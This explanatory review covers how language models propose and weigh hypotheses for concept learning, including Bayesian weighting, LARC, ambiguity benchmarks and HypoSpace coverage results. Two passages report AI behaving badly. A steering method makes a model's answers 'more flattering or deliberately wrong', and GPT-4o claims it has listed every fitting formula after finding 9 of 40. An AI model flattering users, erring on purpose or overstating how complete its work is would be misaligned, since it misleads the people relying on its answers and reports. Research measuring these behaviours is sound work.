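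People who explain a task with a few examples rarely choose them at random. Someone who means "even numbers" might write 2, 4, 8 and 16 because those came to mind first, and the formula would then favour "powers of two" by almost 5,000 to 1. Someone who means "powers of two except 32" and wants to be understood would probably mention 32. Ellis notes that a helpful teacher chooses examples with the learner in mind, and that models of teaching have the teacher and learner reason about each other. The 2023 model does not include this reasoning.

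### From infinitely many sentences to a hundred

No system can sum over every English sentence, so Ellis draws a sample from a proposal distribution, q(C | X_1, ..., X_K). For the number game, the proposer is Codex, an OpenAI model trained on source code. The prompt contains four sample concepts, such as "The number is a power of 3", followed by the examples and the words "The number is", and Codex completes the sentence.

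A standard method called importance sampling gives each sampled sentence the weight

w(C) = p(C) × p(X_1, ..., X_K | C) / q(C | X_1, ..., X_K)

and then scales the weights to sum to one. Dividing by q corrects for the proposer's habits. Suppose Codex writes "powers of two" with probability 0.8. In 100 draws the sentence turns up about 80 times, and after each copy's weight is divided by 0.8, the copies together count for 100 times the prior times the likelihood. A sentence with a probability of 0.01 turns up about once, and dividing by 0.01 gives it the same factor of 100. On average, then, a rule's total weight doesn't depend on how fond the proposer is of it.

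GPT-4 did not reveal the probability of the sentences it wrote, so Ellis needed a shortcut. The system deletes repeated sentences and weights each remaining one by its prior times its likelihood:

w(C) = p(C) × p(X_1, ..., X_K | C), for each distinct C in the sample

Codex did provide its probabilities, so the shortcut could be compared with proper importance sampling on the number game. The shortcut matched human ratings as well or slightly better.

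Neither method gives any weight to a sentence that the proposer didn't write. If the proposer writes "powers of two except 32" once in a hundred draws on average, a sample of 100 will miss that rule about 37% of the time. The shortcut merges only identical sentences. "A power of two" and "two raised to some power" stay separate, so a concept with many common phrasings can be counted several times.

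*Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026) describes another method, which has no explicit prior. A language model revises a set of English hypotheses as more labelled data arrives. The method treats the model as a black box and can't compute the probability of a whole sentence, so it weights the hypotheses by likelihood alone. The prior affects the result only through which hypotheses the model writes.

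In one of their tests, the hidden rule was that a number's label is 1 if its digits add up to an even number. The weighted hypotheses classified new cases perfectly in every run. A vote among five separate runs without weights averaged 67.2% accuracy, because wrong rules outvoted correct ones. The likelihood was enough here because the data contradicted the wrong rules. In a task with labelled examples, the two power rules would tie on likelihood as long as 32 never came up, and the prediction for 32 would depend on how many copies of each rule the model had written.

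### Learning the prior from people's judgments

Tenenbaum set the prior by hand, giving half of it to the few dozen arithmetical rules and half to the 5,050 intervals. An arithmetical rule therefore started with roughly 150 times the weight of an average interval. A prior can also include knowledge about the situation. Murphy gives the examples 1200, 1500, 900 and 1400. If they come from an arithmetical rule, 400 seems likely to belong and 1183 doesn't, but the reverse is true if they are healthy cholesterol levels.

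Nobody could set a prior by hand for every English sentence, so Ellis tried two automatic priors. The first is the probability that CodeGen, a small open language model, assigns to the sentence. This pretrained prior gives high weight to phrases that resemble the model's training text.

The second is tuned to people. An existing neural network turns each sentence into a list of 384 numbers, φ(C), that capture aspects of its meaning and wording. The system learns one weight for each of those numbers, collected in θ, and sets

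p_θ(C) ∝ exp(θ · φ(C))

The dot stands for multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. The data for learning θ are people's ratings of whether a test number belongs with a set of examples. Let r be the average rating, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let p be the model's probability for the same test number. The best θ is the one that maximises

Σ over all ratings of r × log p + (1 − r) × log(1 − p)

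Each term is highest when p equals r. The fitting needs only people's ratings of numbers, so nobody has to write or judge a rule. If people are nearly certain that 32 belongs with 16, 8, 2 and 64, the fitting lowers the prior of sentences like "powers of two except 32", because those sentences predict that 32 doesn't belong.

Ellis fits two further adjustments to the same ratings. The first, a temperature T, raises every weight to the power 1/T before scaling. A temperature of 2 would change the posteriors in the table from 96%, 4% and almost nothing to about 82%, 17% and 1%. The second, a Platt transform, stretches or shifts the final probabilities to match how people use a rating scale from 1 to 7. A close match with people after these adjustments doesn't show that the raw posteriors were right.

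Fitting adjusts around 400 parameters, nearly all of them in θ. Ellis evaluates the model only on ratings held out from the fitting, but other ratings for the same example sets remain in the fitting data. The evaluation therefore tests predictions for new numbers better than it tests predictions for new concepts. Since r is an average over eight people, the tuned prior reflects what people typically mean. If one person has an unusual rule in mind, the tuned prior could give that rule less weight.

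### How closely the 2023 model matches people

After 50 to 100 proposals, the pretrained prior matched human ratings fairly well, and the tuned prior matched them very closely. Ellis then changed parts of the system to see which mattered. The fit was poor when Codex proposed rules without seeing the examples, because there are too many possible rules to guess blindly. Writing the hypotheses in Python instead of English also made the fit clearly worse, even with a prior tuned for code.

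Replacing Codex with the open model LLaMA 2 as proposer worsened the fit when the sample was small, but LLaMA 2 nearly matched Codex when the sample was large enough. Reweighting can therefore compensate for a weaker proposer, provided that the sample contains good candidates.

GPT-4 also answered yes or no for each test number without writing a rule. Ellis found its judgments "decidedly different from humans", but that doesn't make them wrong, because there is no correct answer to whether 30 belongs with 60. Bazigaran and Sohn have since compared people and language models on this game in more detail.

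Ellis also compared the model with DreamCoder, a system that writes programs in a small hand-made language and trains a neural network to propose them. DreamCoder considered about 10,000 programs per problem, a hundred times as many as Ellis's model, and still matched people less well. It found programs that fit the examples in all eight problems, so failure to find a fitting rule doesn't explain the gap. Ellis attributes the gap partly to the difference between English and code and partly to how each system set its parameters, because of the two, only Ellis's model learned directly from human ratings. The comparison with the tuned Python version is better evidence for the advantage of English, because that version learned from the same ratings.

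A second experiment used concepts with a right answer. The data came from an earlier study in which 1,596 people learned 112 logical concepts by labelling coloured shapes in small batches and seeing the correct labels after each batch. GPT-4 proposed the rules. The likelihood has no 1/|C| term here because the learner sees both members and non-members. It gives older examples less weight to imitate forgetting.

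With 100 proposals per batch and a tuned prior, the model accounted for 81% of the variation in people's answers and came within 3% of their accuracy. Tuning mattered more than in the number game because a logical concept can be phrased in many ways, and the pretrained prior depended strongly on the phrasing. A more traditional Bayesian model, which searched over logical formulas, fitted people's answers somewhat less well after about a billion search steps.

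When Ellis tuned the prior for correct answers instead of a match with people, the model became slightly more accurate than people but predicted their answers less well. With the prior tuned to match people, the model also reproduced some of their mistakes. For example, when a concept picked out the largest object only if it was also blue, both the people and the model seem to have learned "the largest blue object" instead.

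### Updating the pool as examples arrive

Ellis's number-game model draws one sample of rules after seeing all the examples. People usually get examples one at a time, and a learner that chooses its own tests needs to update its beliefs after each result. Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning*, adapted a method called sequential Monte Carlo for this purpose. The system keeps a small pool of rules, known as particles, and repeats three steps for each new example:

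1. A language model sees the current rules and the examples so far. It rewrites the rules that fit worst, while those that fit best stay as they are.
2. The system recalculates every rule's weight using all the examples so far.
3. It draws a new pool of the same size, in which each rule's chance of selection is proportional to its weight. Strong rules may appear several times, and weak ones tend to disappear.

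The weight in step 2 works out to

w(h) ∝ p(h) × p(all examples so far | h) / q(h | current pool, all examples so far)

where h is a rule. This is the importance weight from before, except that the proposer now also sees the previous rules. The full formula contains an average over the old pool as well, but that average is the same for every new rule and cancels when the weights are scaled.

The researchers proved that if the weights are correct on average before an update, they are also correct on average after it. The average is over many repetitions of the whole procedure, so a single run can still lose the correct rule. The proof divides by q, so it only works for rules the proposer has some chance of writing.

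They tested the method on Zendo, a game in which players work out a hidden rule about scenes built from coloured blocks. After seven trials of their own, players judge eight new scenes. Updating after each trial gave an expected score of 6.55 out of 8. Proposing rules from all the trials at once and then refining them gave 6.18, and people scored 5.26.

The version that scored best used hard rules, which a scene either meets or fails. A version with fuzzy rules, where the outcome follows the rule only most of the time, resembled people more closely. It scored 5.35, close to people, and accounted for 57% of the variation in how people did on different kinds of scenes, compared with 10% for hard rules. The resemblance grew with the number of calls to the language model up to a point, then declined. A designer who wants to predict people's guesses, rather than find the rule, may therefore choose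 fuzzy rules and fewer calls.

### Pairing English with Python

Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues applied the same method to a wider range of tasks, including choosing experiments and questions, in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (September 2026). Each hypothesis now pairs an English description with a Python program. The prior depends on the length of the description, and the likelihood depends on how well the program's output matches the examples.

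In this version, q gives the same probability to every rule in the current pool and every rule the language model has just proposed. q therefore cancels out, and the weight becomes prior times likelihood, as in Ellis's shortcut. Rules outside that combined list can't be selected, so the 2024 guarantee doesn't cover rules the language model fails to propose.

The weights also differ from Ellis's. For number concepts, the prior is proportional to e^(−number of words), so each extra word divides it by about 2.7. The likelihood depends only on whether each example agrees with the rule, with a small allowance for mislabelled examples, and has no 1/|C| term. With the wordings in the table above, this formula would give "even numbers" about 71% and "powers of two" about 26% after 16, 8, 2 and 64. People's ratings strongly favoured powers of two. A preference for short descriptions can't replace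 the size principle when the examples are random draws from the concept.

The list-function tasks don't raise this problem, because each example shows an input with its correct output. The tasks come from *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues, 2024). One easy rule repeats every element, so 9, 2 becomes 9, 9, 2, 2, and nearly all participants learned it within three examples. About half never found a harder rule, which outputs the third, second and first elements, then the number 4, then the fifth and seventh elements.

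Rule and colleagues built a model that searches through programs. The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length, so they added operations that revise whole programs, for instance by replacing the parts that differ between similar lines with a variable. These operations made the search far more efficient than earlier methods, but in the 2026 comparison the model still went through up to 500,000 programs for each new example.

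Piriyakulkij and colleagues used 5 proposals from a language model. Across 250 list functions, their model predicted which ones people find easy or hard far better than the program search did. They also compared learning curves, which show how accuracy changes from one example to the next, on 100 of the functions. Their model came closest to people's curves on 70. The program search and a version of their model that processed all the examples at once each came closest on about half of the other 30.

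The comparison between 5 and 500,000 includes only the candidates considered during a task, not the enormous amount of text and computing used to train the language model. The model's good first guesses come from that training.

### When the order of examples matters

Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihoods of the examples, and a product is the same in any order. People's judgments aren't. Thaker, Tenenbaum and Gershman (2017) showed people the same seven numbers in one of two orders:

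| Position of 31 | Order of the examples | What people tended to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36, 39 | Numbers around 30 |
| Late | 30, 33, 24, 21, 36, 31, 39 | Multiples of three, with 31 ignored |

After seeing 30, 31 and 33, people settled on "numbers around 30" and kept that idea even though the next four numbers were all multiples of three. When 31 came near the end instead, people had already settled on multiples of three.

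The model of Piriyakulkij and colleagues reproduced both patterns. It can do so because it keeps only a limited pool of rules. An early 31 counts against "multiples of three" when little evidence supports that rule, so the rule can drop out of the pool before the later examples arrive. It can return only if the language model proposes it again.

In some trials, people also had to remember three unrelated numbers, which made them stick more strongly to their first idea. The researchers imitated this by cutting the pool from 70 rules to 20, and the model's predictions shifted in the same way.

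Sensitivity to the order of examples is a success for a theory of human learning but a defect in a system that is supposed to find out what someone meant, because the order in which a person happens to list examples shouldn't change the answer. Larger pools of hypotheses reduce the problem, as does asking for new ones based on all the examples.

### Why the proposer was not a reasoning model

Piriyakulkij and colleagues used GPT-4 as their main proposer, although much stronger models were available by September 2026. They avoided reasoning models, which developers train further to work through a problem at length before answering, for two reasons. They consider human associative learning closer to a language model's initial training on text than to the heavily supervised training that reasoning models receive afterwards. They also argue that probabilistic inference needs many plausible hypotheses,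 while reasoning models learn to output the single answer that earns the most reward.

The first reason matters only for a model of the human mind, but the second would matter for any system that weighs proposals, because training that narrows the range of candidates could remove the intended rule before the weighing begins. The researchers base the second reason on how reasoning models are trained, not on a measured difference between the two kinds of proposer.

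## Whether words and code can express what a person meant

A system that writes its hypotheses in English can find only rules that English can express. In *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines* (2021), Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues turned ARC into a two-player game to see how often people can put a rule into words that someone else can follow. The game produced LARC, the collection of human-written rules that Wang and colleagues later gave to GPT-4.

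One player, the describer, sees the examples of an ARC task and writes instructions in three parts: what the input will look like, how large the output grid is, and how to make the output. The other player, the builder, gets the instructions and a new input grid but never sees the examples. The builder succeeds only if every cell of the output is right. Describers also had to build an output from their own instructions, and the researchers discarded the instructions of those who failed. The final analysis included 323 people recruited online.

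| What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one description that worked for a builder | 354 of 400 (88%) |
| Describers who could build from their own description | 75% on average |
| Builders who drew the correct output | 50% on average |

The 88% is evidence that most of the tasks can be described in English well enough for a stranger to produce the right output. But one success on one new grid doesn't prove that the description determines the right output for every possible grid. The other 46 tasks also don't prove that some rules can't be put into words, since the researchers had a limited budget and another describer might have done better.

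The 50% figure reflects how reliably people interpret each other's instructions. Builders only received descriptions whose writers had passed the check, so about half the time, someone who could apply a rule wrote instructions that the next person failed to follow. Careless builders probably account for some of these failures. Describers got better at passing their own check with practice, but builders didn't improve, probably because they had no control over the instructions they received.

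### What people put into their instructions

The successful descriptions contained 642 different words, even after the researchers grouped colours, numbers and pronouns. Acquaviva and colleagues designed a programming language for the same tasks, with 103 basic operations. They kept having to add operations, and could not guarantee that the final language covered every task. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because many English words don't name an operation. A larger programming language also makes the search for a program harder. With 103 operations there are about 11.6 billion sequences of five, compared with 100,000 if the search could first be narrowed to the ten relevant operations.

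Ellis gives a clearer example of concepts that a designed language could not express. He invented two concepts about coloured shapes, "shapes with the majority color" and "shapes with the least common color". The 16 people he tested learned them quickly, and his English-based model learned them too. The traditional Bayesian model could not, because no combination of its 28 logical operations expressed either concept. Its designers could have added a way to count colours, but they would have had to foresee the need.

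People also wrote much more than steps to carry out. Acquaviva and colleagues labelled 532 phrases from successful descriptions by what each phrase did. Three kinds turned out to be about equally common:

- steps, such as "Fill each enclosed hole with yellow"
- framing, which points out what matters in the grid before any step
- checks, such as "You should end up with all blue boxes touching each other"

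Describers also restated steps in different words to prevent misreading. A program that treats every phrase as a command will make errors on such text. The researchers suggest that people add this extra text because they expect the steps alone to be ambiguous.

Acquaviva and colleagues used a program to search for solutions in their 103-operation language. It solved only 1 of 183 test tasks from the words alone and 18 from the examples alone. The best version, which used both and had extra training on artificial pairs of sentences and programs, solved 22. The examples were essential because the search could test each program on them.

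A small trial with GPT-4 showed how words and examples can each clarify what the other leaves unclear. In one task, the instructions were about drilling a hole, and GPT-4 failed until it also saw the examples. In another, it failed with the examples alone because it missed a rule stated in the instructions, that the colours depended on the sizes of the shapes.

### One sentence can stand for several rules

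Even "powers of two" is ambiguous. Earlier tables started at 2, but 1 is also a power of two, because 2^0 = 1. The examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 fit both readings. A model that translates the phrase into Python has to choose one. If it chooses wrongly, the system gives the wrong answer for 1 even though the candidate pool contains the right words.

Ellis's system writes a single program for each sentence. He points out that the prior over sentences then acts as a prior over programs:

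p(program) = Σ over sentences of p(sentence) × p(program | sentence)

With one program per sentence, the last factor is 1 for the chosen program and 0 for every other reading. A system could instead sample several translations of each sentence and keep them all. If 30% of the translations of "powers of two" left out 1, that reading would get 30% of the sentence's prior instead of none. Hypothesis Search writes several programs per rule, but its tests can't distinguish between two readings that both fit the examples.

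*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) provides some early evidence on how well language models handle ambiguous sentences. It introduces AmbiEnt, a collection of 1,645 sentence pairs. About 35% of the pairs are ambiguous, and each of these comes with a rewrite for every reading. For example, "John and Anna are married" can mean that they are married to each other or that each has a spouse.

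When GPT-4 wrote out the readings, people judged it right on 32% of the examples, compared with about 90% for the collection's own rewrites. GPT-4 also gave contradictory answers for 76% of the pairs of readings, answering that the sentence might mean either one, that it could only mean the first, and that it could only mean the second.

Later results depend heavily on the test. *Correct-Detect* (2025) used a small part of AmbiEnt, containing 62 ambiguous items, and asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B whether the first sentence of each item was ambiguous. The models detected the ambiguity in at most 21% of cases. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten older models on factual questions, such as who played Annie, a role that different actresses took in different films. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones,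 though they often called clear questions ambiguous too. When asked only to answer the questions, they nearly always did so without mentioning the ambiguity.

A model may also contain information about ambiguity that doesn't show in its answers. *Trick or Neat* (Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) studied small models, with about 7 billion parameters, that did poorly when asked whether a sentence was ambiguous. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations could tell ambiguous from unambiguous sentences with about 90% accuracy. But the sentences were all variations of "The man saw the woman with the telescope", so the classifier may have learned only to tell viewing instruments from other objects.

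### Whether newer models find all the readings

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, tested whether models could list every valid reading of a request to a database. For example, in "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the budget may or may not apply to the horror films. The models had to write out each reading and a database query for it, and the researchers checked the queries by running them.

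They also trained a small model to do this, with two rewards. If a request was ambiguous, the reward was

recall = (valid answers found) / (all valid answers)

and if it was clear, the reward was

precision = (valid answers found) / (all answers given)

The first reward encourages the model to find every reading, and the second discourages it from inventing readings. The table shows how often each model found all the valid answers to an ambiguous request. The trained model's training data included Ambrosia but not AmbiQT, which uses more complex databases.

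| Model | Ambrosia | AmbiQT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, with instructions to list readings | 3.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3 235B, with the same instructions | 18.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning version | 12.2% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained to list readings | 74.1% | 49.1% |

The trained model did best on both tests despite being far smaller than the 235B models, so size wasn't the main obstacle. A bad query can also cause a missed answer, since the models sometimes stated a reading correctly and then wrote a query that didn't follow it. Saparina and Lapata found that sampling an untrained model many times didn't recover the missing readings, so taking more samples may not be enough to get every reading of a rule into the candidate pool.

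Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, although stronger models have come out since. They made a simulated user for each reading of an ambiguous request and let the model answer or ask questions. On the Ambrosia benchmark, the two models averaged 0.89 wrong assumptions per conversation. Only 38% of Opus's conversations and 36% of GPT-5.4's had no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions.

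These percentages are close to what guessing would achieve. The 1,141 requests had 2,689 readings in total, so a model that always answered with one valid reading would satisfy 42% of the simulated users straight away. The models usually chose one reading, and most of the users had another in mind, so the low scores don't mean that the models misunderstood English.

*What Is a Clarification?* (2026) distinguishes all the valid readings of a question from those a particular model can produce, and finds that larger, more capable models tend to produce more of the valid readings.

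### When readers of a written rule disagree

The same problem affects the written principles that developers use to train AI models. A rule such as "minimize harm" may cover only physical injury, or it may also cover hurt feelings and damaged reputations. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) took 56 rules from the principles Anthropic published for its Claude models. Five open-weight language models judged whether the replies in 1,000 real conversations followed each rule. For 20 of the rules, the five models agreed unanimously in fewer than half of the conversations.

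The researchers measured disagreement by entropy. If P(y) is the share of judges who give verdict y, then

D = −Σ over y of P(y) × log P(y)

With base-2 logarithms and two possible verdicts, D is 0 when all five judges agree, 0.72 when one dissents, and 0.97 when they split three to two.

He and colleagues then told every judge to read the rule in the same way, for example narrowly or broadly, an approach borrowed from how courts interpret laws. This generally reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules, though the best instruction varied from rule to rule. Rewriting the rules to be clearer also helped. But five judges told to read "harm" narrowly may agree with each other and still miss what the rule's author meant. Some of the judges' original disagreement may also have come from error rather than ambiguity.

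### Concepts that people recognise but can't define

Numbers, grids and databases are easy cases because words and programs can refer to their parts exactly. Concepts that people learn by seeing or doing, such as "dog" and "chewing", are harder to write rules for, and Ellis left them out.

Naming such a concept is easier than defining it. "The picture shows a dog" is a good hypothesis for anyone who can recognise a dog. A Python program that only compares pixel values can't use it, but a program could instead call an image-recognition model. Ellis suggests replacing the Python program with a neural network that judges directly how well an example matches a sentence. Andreas and colleagues had already used such a network for pictures, though it sometimes misapplied a correct description.

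A name for a concept only helps if the writer and the reader understand it the same way. Someone might consistently sort holiday photos by whether they "feel like home" without being able to explain the difference. The phrase reminds that person of the concept but doesn't give anyone else a way to apply it. The person could point to a few example photos instead, but the task would be ambiguous again because those photos may fit many different rules.

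Graded concepts raise a different difficulty because they have no sharp boundary. In the number game, people's ratings for some sets of examples fell off gradually on either side of 20, as if the concept were "numbers around 20". A system with only sharp rules can imitate this by spreading probability over several ranges. If it gives one third each to 19–21, 17–23 and 15–25, then 20 has a 100% probability of belonging to the concept, 22 has 67%, 24 has 33% and 26 has 0%.

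The imitation breaks down when the system asks a question. If the person says that 24 belongs, only the widest range survives, and the system becomes certain that 25 belongs and 26 doesn't. Someone who meant "around 20" as a matter of degree never had such a boundary in mind. A program can express degrees directly, for instance with

d(x) = exp(−(x − 20)² / 18)

which gives 1 for 20, about 0.61 for 23 and about 0.14 for 26. But the formula needs a number, here 18, that sets how fast membership falls, and "around 20" doesn't supply one. The person may not have a definite value in mind either.

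Tacit skill is know-how that people can use but can't fully state, such as keeping a bicycle upright or telling when dough has been kneaded enough. Instructions help, but beginners still have to practise. A rule such as "knead until the dough feels right" depends on a judgment that the rule doesn't explain. LARC provides little evidence about such cases, because all its tasks use small grids of coloured cells.

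### Is language enough?

Ellis calls language "a vast reservoir of human concepts" that people can freely combine. People use language to teach one another an enormous range of things, which suggests that it can express most of the concepts they want to share. LARC supports this for abstract puzzles.

Counting also shows that no language can describe everything briefly. The number game has 2^100 possible sets, but fewer than 2^90 binary strings are shorter than 90 digits, so any fixed code can give fewer than one set in a thousand a description that short. Most sets have to be spelled out almost member by member. This matters little for number rules, because people seldom have an arbitrary list of numbers in mind when they give a few examples.

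Perceptual concepts weaken the argument, because someone can learn to recognise a face without ever having a description of it. People can therefore hold concepts they can't describe. Teachers don't rely on words alone, since they also demonstrate and correct mistakes. Ellis himself notes strong evidence that thinking doesn't need to involve the brain's language areas, and he treats English only as a practical approximation to the language of thought.

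The case for language as a hypothesis space is therefore strong for rules about numbers, lists, grids and records, where the more common problem is that a reader picks the wrong meaning. It is weaker for concepts without a shared name. Code doesn't remove that limit, because a programmer who can't describe a concept will usually struggle to program it. Python can express any computable rule about whole numbers, but hypotheses written in Python matched people's judgments less well than those written in English.

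### Coining new words

If no existing word fits, another option is to coin one. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people and machines have different concepts and need new words to refer to each other's. A useful new word has to replace a long explanation without being too vague or too narrow.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) showed how to teach a language model such a word. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers added an embedding for a new word and trained only that embedding on examples of a concept. Including the new word in a request could then make the model's answers shorter, more flattering or deliberately wrong, depending on the concept.

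The method also lets researchers directly compare a learned concept with a description of it. Hewitt and colleagues asked the model what the new word meant, then replaced the word in a request with the model's explanation. If the explanation has the same effect as the word, it captures at least part of what the embedding does.

Some explanations worked without making sense to people. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) describes a new word that stood for one-sentence answers. The model gave "lack" as a synonym, and asking for "a lack answer" made its answers much shorter. A person who read "lack" in a list of candidate rules would not know that it meant "short". People therefore cannot always check a hypothesis, even when it is written in English.

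In principle, a model could learn from examples a new word for the photos that "feel like home", and then use it in longer rules, such as "photos that feel like home, except those taken at night". Hewitt and colleagues tested new words only for controlling how a model writes, not for sorting cases by a rule that someone had in mind. A word learned from only a few photos would also be ambiguous. If the photos all happened to show kitchens, the word might come to mean "kitchen".

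## How many of the fitting rules a model proposes

A model may never propose a rule that is easy to put into words, such as "powers of two except 32". GPT-4's 64 proposals per task included a correct rule for only 49 of 100 ARC tasks. The chance that a rule is proposed depends on the probability the model assigns it and the number of samples drawn.

### The chance of getting one particular rule

Suppose a model writes a certain rule with probability p each time, and the draws are independent, meaning that the prompt stays the same and earlier answers don't affect later ones. The model misses the rule on one draw with probability 1 − p and on all N draws with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that the rule appears at least once is therefore

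1 − (1 − p)^N

For small p, a 90% chance of seeing the rule takes about 2.3/p draws:

| Probability of the rule on each draw | Chance that it appears in 64 draws | Draws needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 22 |
| 0.01 | 47% | 230 |
| 0.001 | 6% | about 2,300 |
| 0.0001 | 0.6% | about 23,000 |

If a model proposes one rule a tenth as often as another, it takes about ten times as many draws to produce it. If the rule's probability p is zero, no number of draws will produce it.

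### The number of different rules found

Adding up this chance over all the fitting rules gives the number of different ones that a model can expect to find. Chen and colleagues use this sum to derive a simple limit. Suppose that a model proposes only fitting rules, and that K favourites hold a share α of the probability. Then

expected number found = Σ over h of [1 − (1 − p(h))^N] ≤ K + N(1 − α)

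where p(h) is the probability of rule h. The favourites can contribute at most K to the total. Any other rule has at most an N × p(h) chance of appearing, and these chances add up to N(1 − α).

For example, imagine 100 fitting rules, of which 5 share 95% of the probability equally and the other 95 share the remaining 5% equally. In 100 draws, a model would find about 10 of the rules on average. If all the rules were equally likely, it would find about 63. With the uneven distribution, it would need about 4,300 draws to find 90. Every proposal would fit the examples, so checking the proposals for correctness would not show how many rules were missing.

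Researchers call this concentration on a few favourites mode collapse. It does less harm if the model's favourites are also the rules that people usually mean. Let π(h) be the chance that someone who gives these examples means rule h. The chance that the candidate pool contains the intended rule is

Σ over h of π(h) × [1 − (1 − p(h))^N]

Recovery rate is the share of all fitting hypotheses that the model proposes at least once. In the example, 100 draws would find only a tenth of the 100 rules. Those draws would include the intended rule about 95% of the time if people meant each rule as often as the model proposes it, but only about 10% of the time if people were equally likely to mean any of the rules. A low recovery rate is therefore most harmful to people with unusual rules in mind.

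### What HypoSpace measured

HypoSpace, which Chen and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measures the recovery rate directly. It has three kinds of task:

- **Causal graphs.** The model sees which variables change when an experimenter disturbs one of them, and proposes arrows of cause and effect. If disturbing A changes B and C, then A may affect both directly, or it may affect B, which in turn affects C.
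- **Block structures.** The model sees from above which columns contain blocks, but not how high they are. Blocks can't float. If three columns are occupied and each can hold up to three blocks, 27 structures fit.
- **Boolean formulas.** The model sees whether each parent and the offspring have a trait, and proposes a logical formula such as "x AND NOT y" for how the trait is inherited.

For each task, the researchers listed every fitting hypothesis within fixed limits, such as a maximum number of operators, so that ordinary software could score the answers. The model usually made as many proposals as there were fitting hypotheses. The three scores are

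validity = (proposals that fit) / (all proposals)

uniqueness = (proposals that don't repeat an earlier one) / (all proposals)

recovery = (different proposals that fit) / (all fitting hypotheses)

Small sets were easy for the best models. With six variables, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 each recovered more than 99% of the causal graphs. The researchers then gave these three models tasks with 160 fitting graphs and 125 fitting block structures. The table shows those results along with the hardest Boolean tasks:

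| Model | Graphs: valid | Graphs: recovered | Blocks: valid | Blocks: recovered | Formulas: valid | Formulas: recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 71.2% | 100% | 75.2% | 65.1% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 72.4% | 100% | 64.8% | 52.2% | 47.4% |
| Grok-4 | 100% | 57.7% | 100% | 79.2% | 40.6% | 36.5% |

Every graph and block structure the models proposed fit the observations, so they missed other fitting structures only because they repeated themselves. On the Boolean tasks, the stronger models also wrote many formulas that contradicted the observations or broke the task's limits. Older models without reasoning training mostly produced duplicates. 68.1% of GPT-4o's formulas were valid, but it found only 14.1% of the formulas that fit.

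The seven models in the study date from 2024 and 2025. Much stronger models have come out since, and they may well cover larger sets of fitting rules before they start repeating rules.

The limit K + N(1 − α) doesn't strictly apply to these results, because it assumes independent draws and the HypoSpace prompts include the model's earlier proposals. With 160 independent draws from 160 graphs, a model would recover at most 63% of them on average, and only if it were equally likely to draw each graph. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered more than that, which suggests that they made some use of the list of earlier proposals. But a model that took full account of the list would never repeat a graph and would have recovered all 160.

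The Boolean results also need careful interpretation, because many of the formulas that HypoSpace counts as different always give the same answers. Two parents can have or lack a trait in four combinations, so there are only 16 ways to assign an outcome to every combination. HypoSpace merges simple variants such as "x AND y" and "y AND x", but not every pair of equivalent formulas. In one test, 40 formulas fit a single observation, although they can represent at most 8 different sets of answers. Missing one of two equivalent formulas does no harm if the goal is only to handle new cases correctly, but it may matter to a geneticist if the two describe different mechanisms.

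### A preference for simple hypotheses

On the hardest Boolean tasks, Chen and colleagues also compared simple hypotheses (formulas with up to three operators) with complex ones (four or five operators). At least 96% of each model's valid proposals were simple. GPT-5 recovered 68% of the simple formulas, but none of the seven models recovered any complex ones.

The bias varied by task. On the six-variable graphs, GPT-5 and Grok-4 recovered at least 99% of both the simple graphs (those with up to three arrows) and the complex ones. Claude Opus 4 recovered 71% of the simple graphs and 36% of the complex ones.

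On the task with 40 fitting formulas, the researchers asked three models to explain their reasoning as they listed hypotheses. All three started with short formulas, moved on to longer ones, and stopped too early. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 23 formulas and Grok-4 found 22 before treating their lists as sufficient. GPT-4o found 9 and claimed to have covered everything. A model's claim that it has no more possibilities to list is therefore poor evidence that it has found them all.

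Favouring simple rules is often reasonable, and the priors in Bayesian systems do so too, but a rule that the model never proposes gets no weight. Rules with exceptions are particularly likely to be missed because they usually take more words than the same rules without exceptions.

### More randomness and more samples

The usual way to get more varied text from a model is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes less likely words more probable. Lee, Koh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Generating Diverse Hypotheses for Inductive Reasoning*, using GPT-4o-mini on list functions and MiniARC. Higher temperatures produced more distinct rules up to a point, but accuracy stopped improving at a temperature of about 1. Well above that, many answers no longer contained a usable program. Excluding the least likely words fixed this problem but also removed the extra variety.

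At a temperature of 1, repeats were already common. On the list functions that GPT-4o-mini failed to solve, the researchers counted two programs as the same if they gave the same outputs for the same inputs:

| Programs sampled | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct programs, on average | 1.40 | 1.79 | 2.92 | 4.56 | 7.89 |

About three quarters of the 32 programs therefore repeated wrong answers. Repetition also occurs outside puzzles. In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026), 240 model-written hypotheses about machine-learning experiments contained 93 distinct claims.

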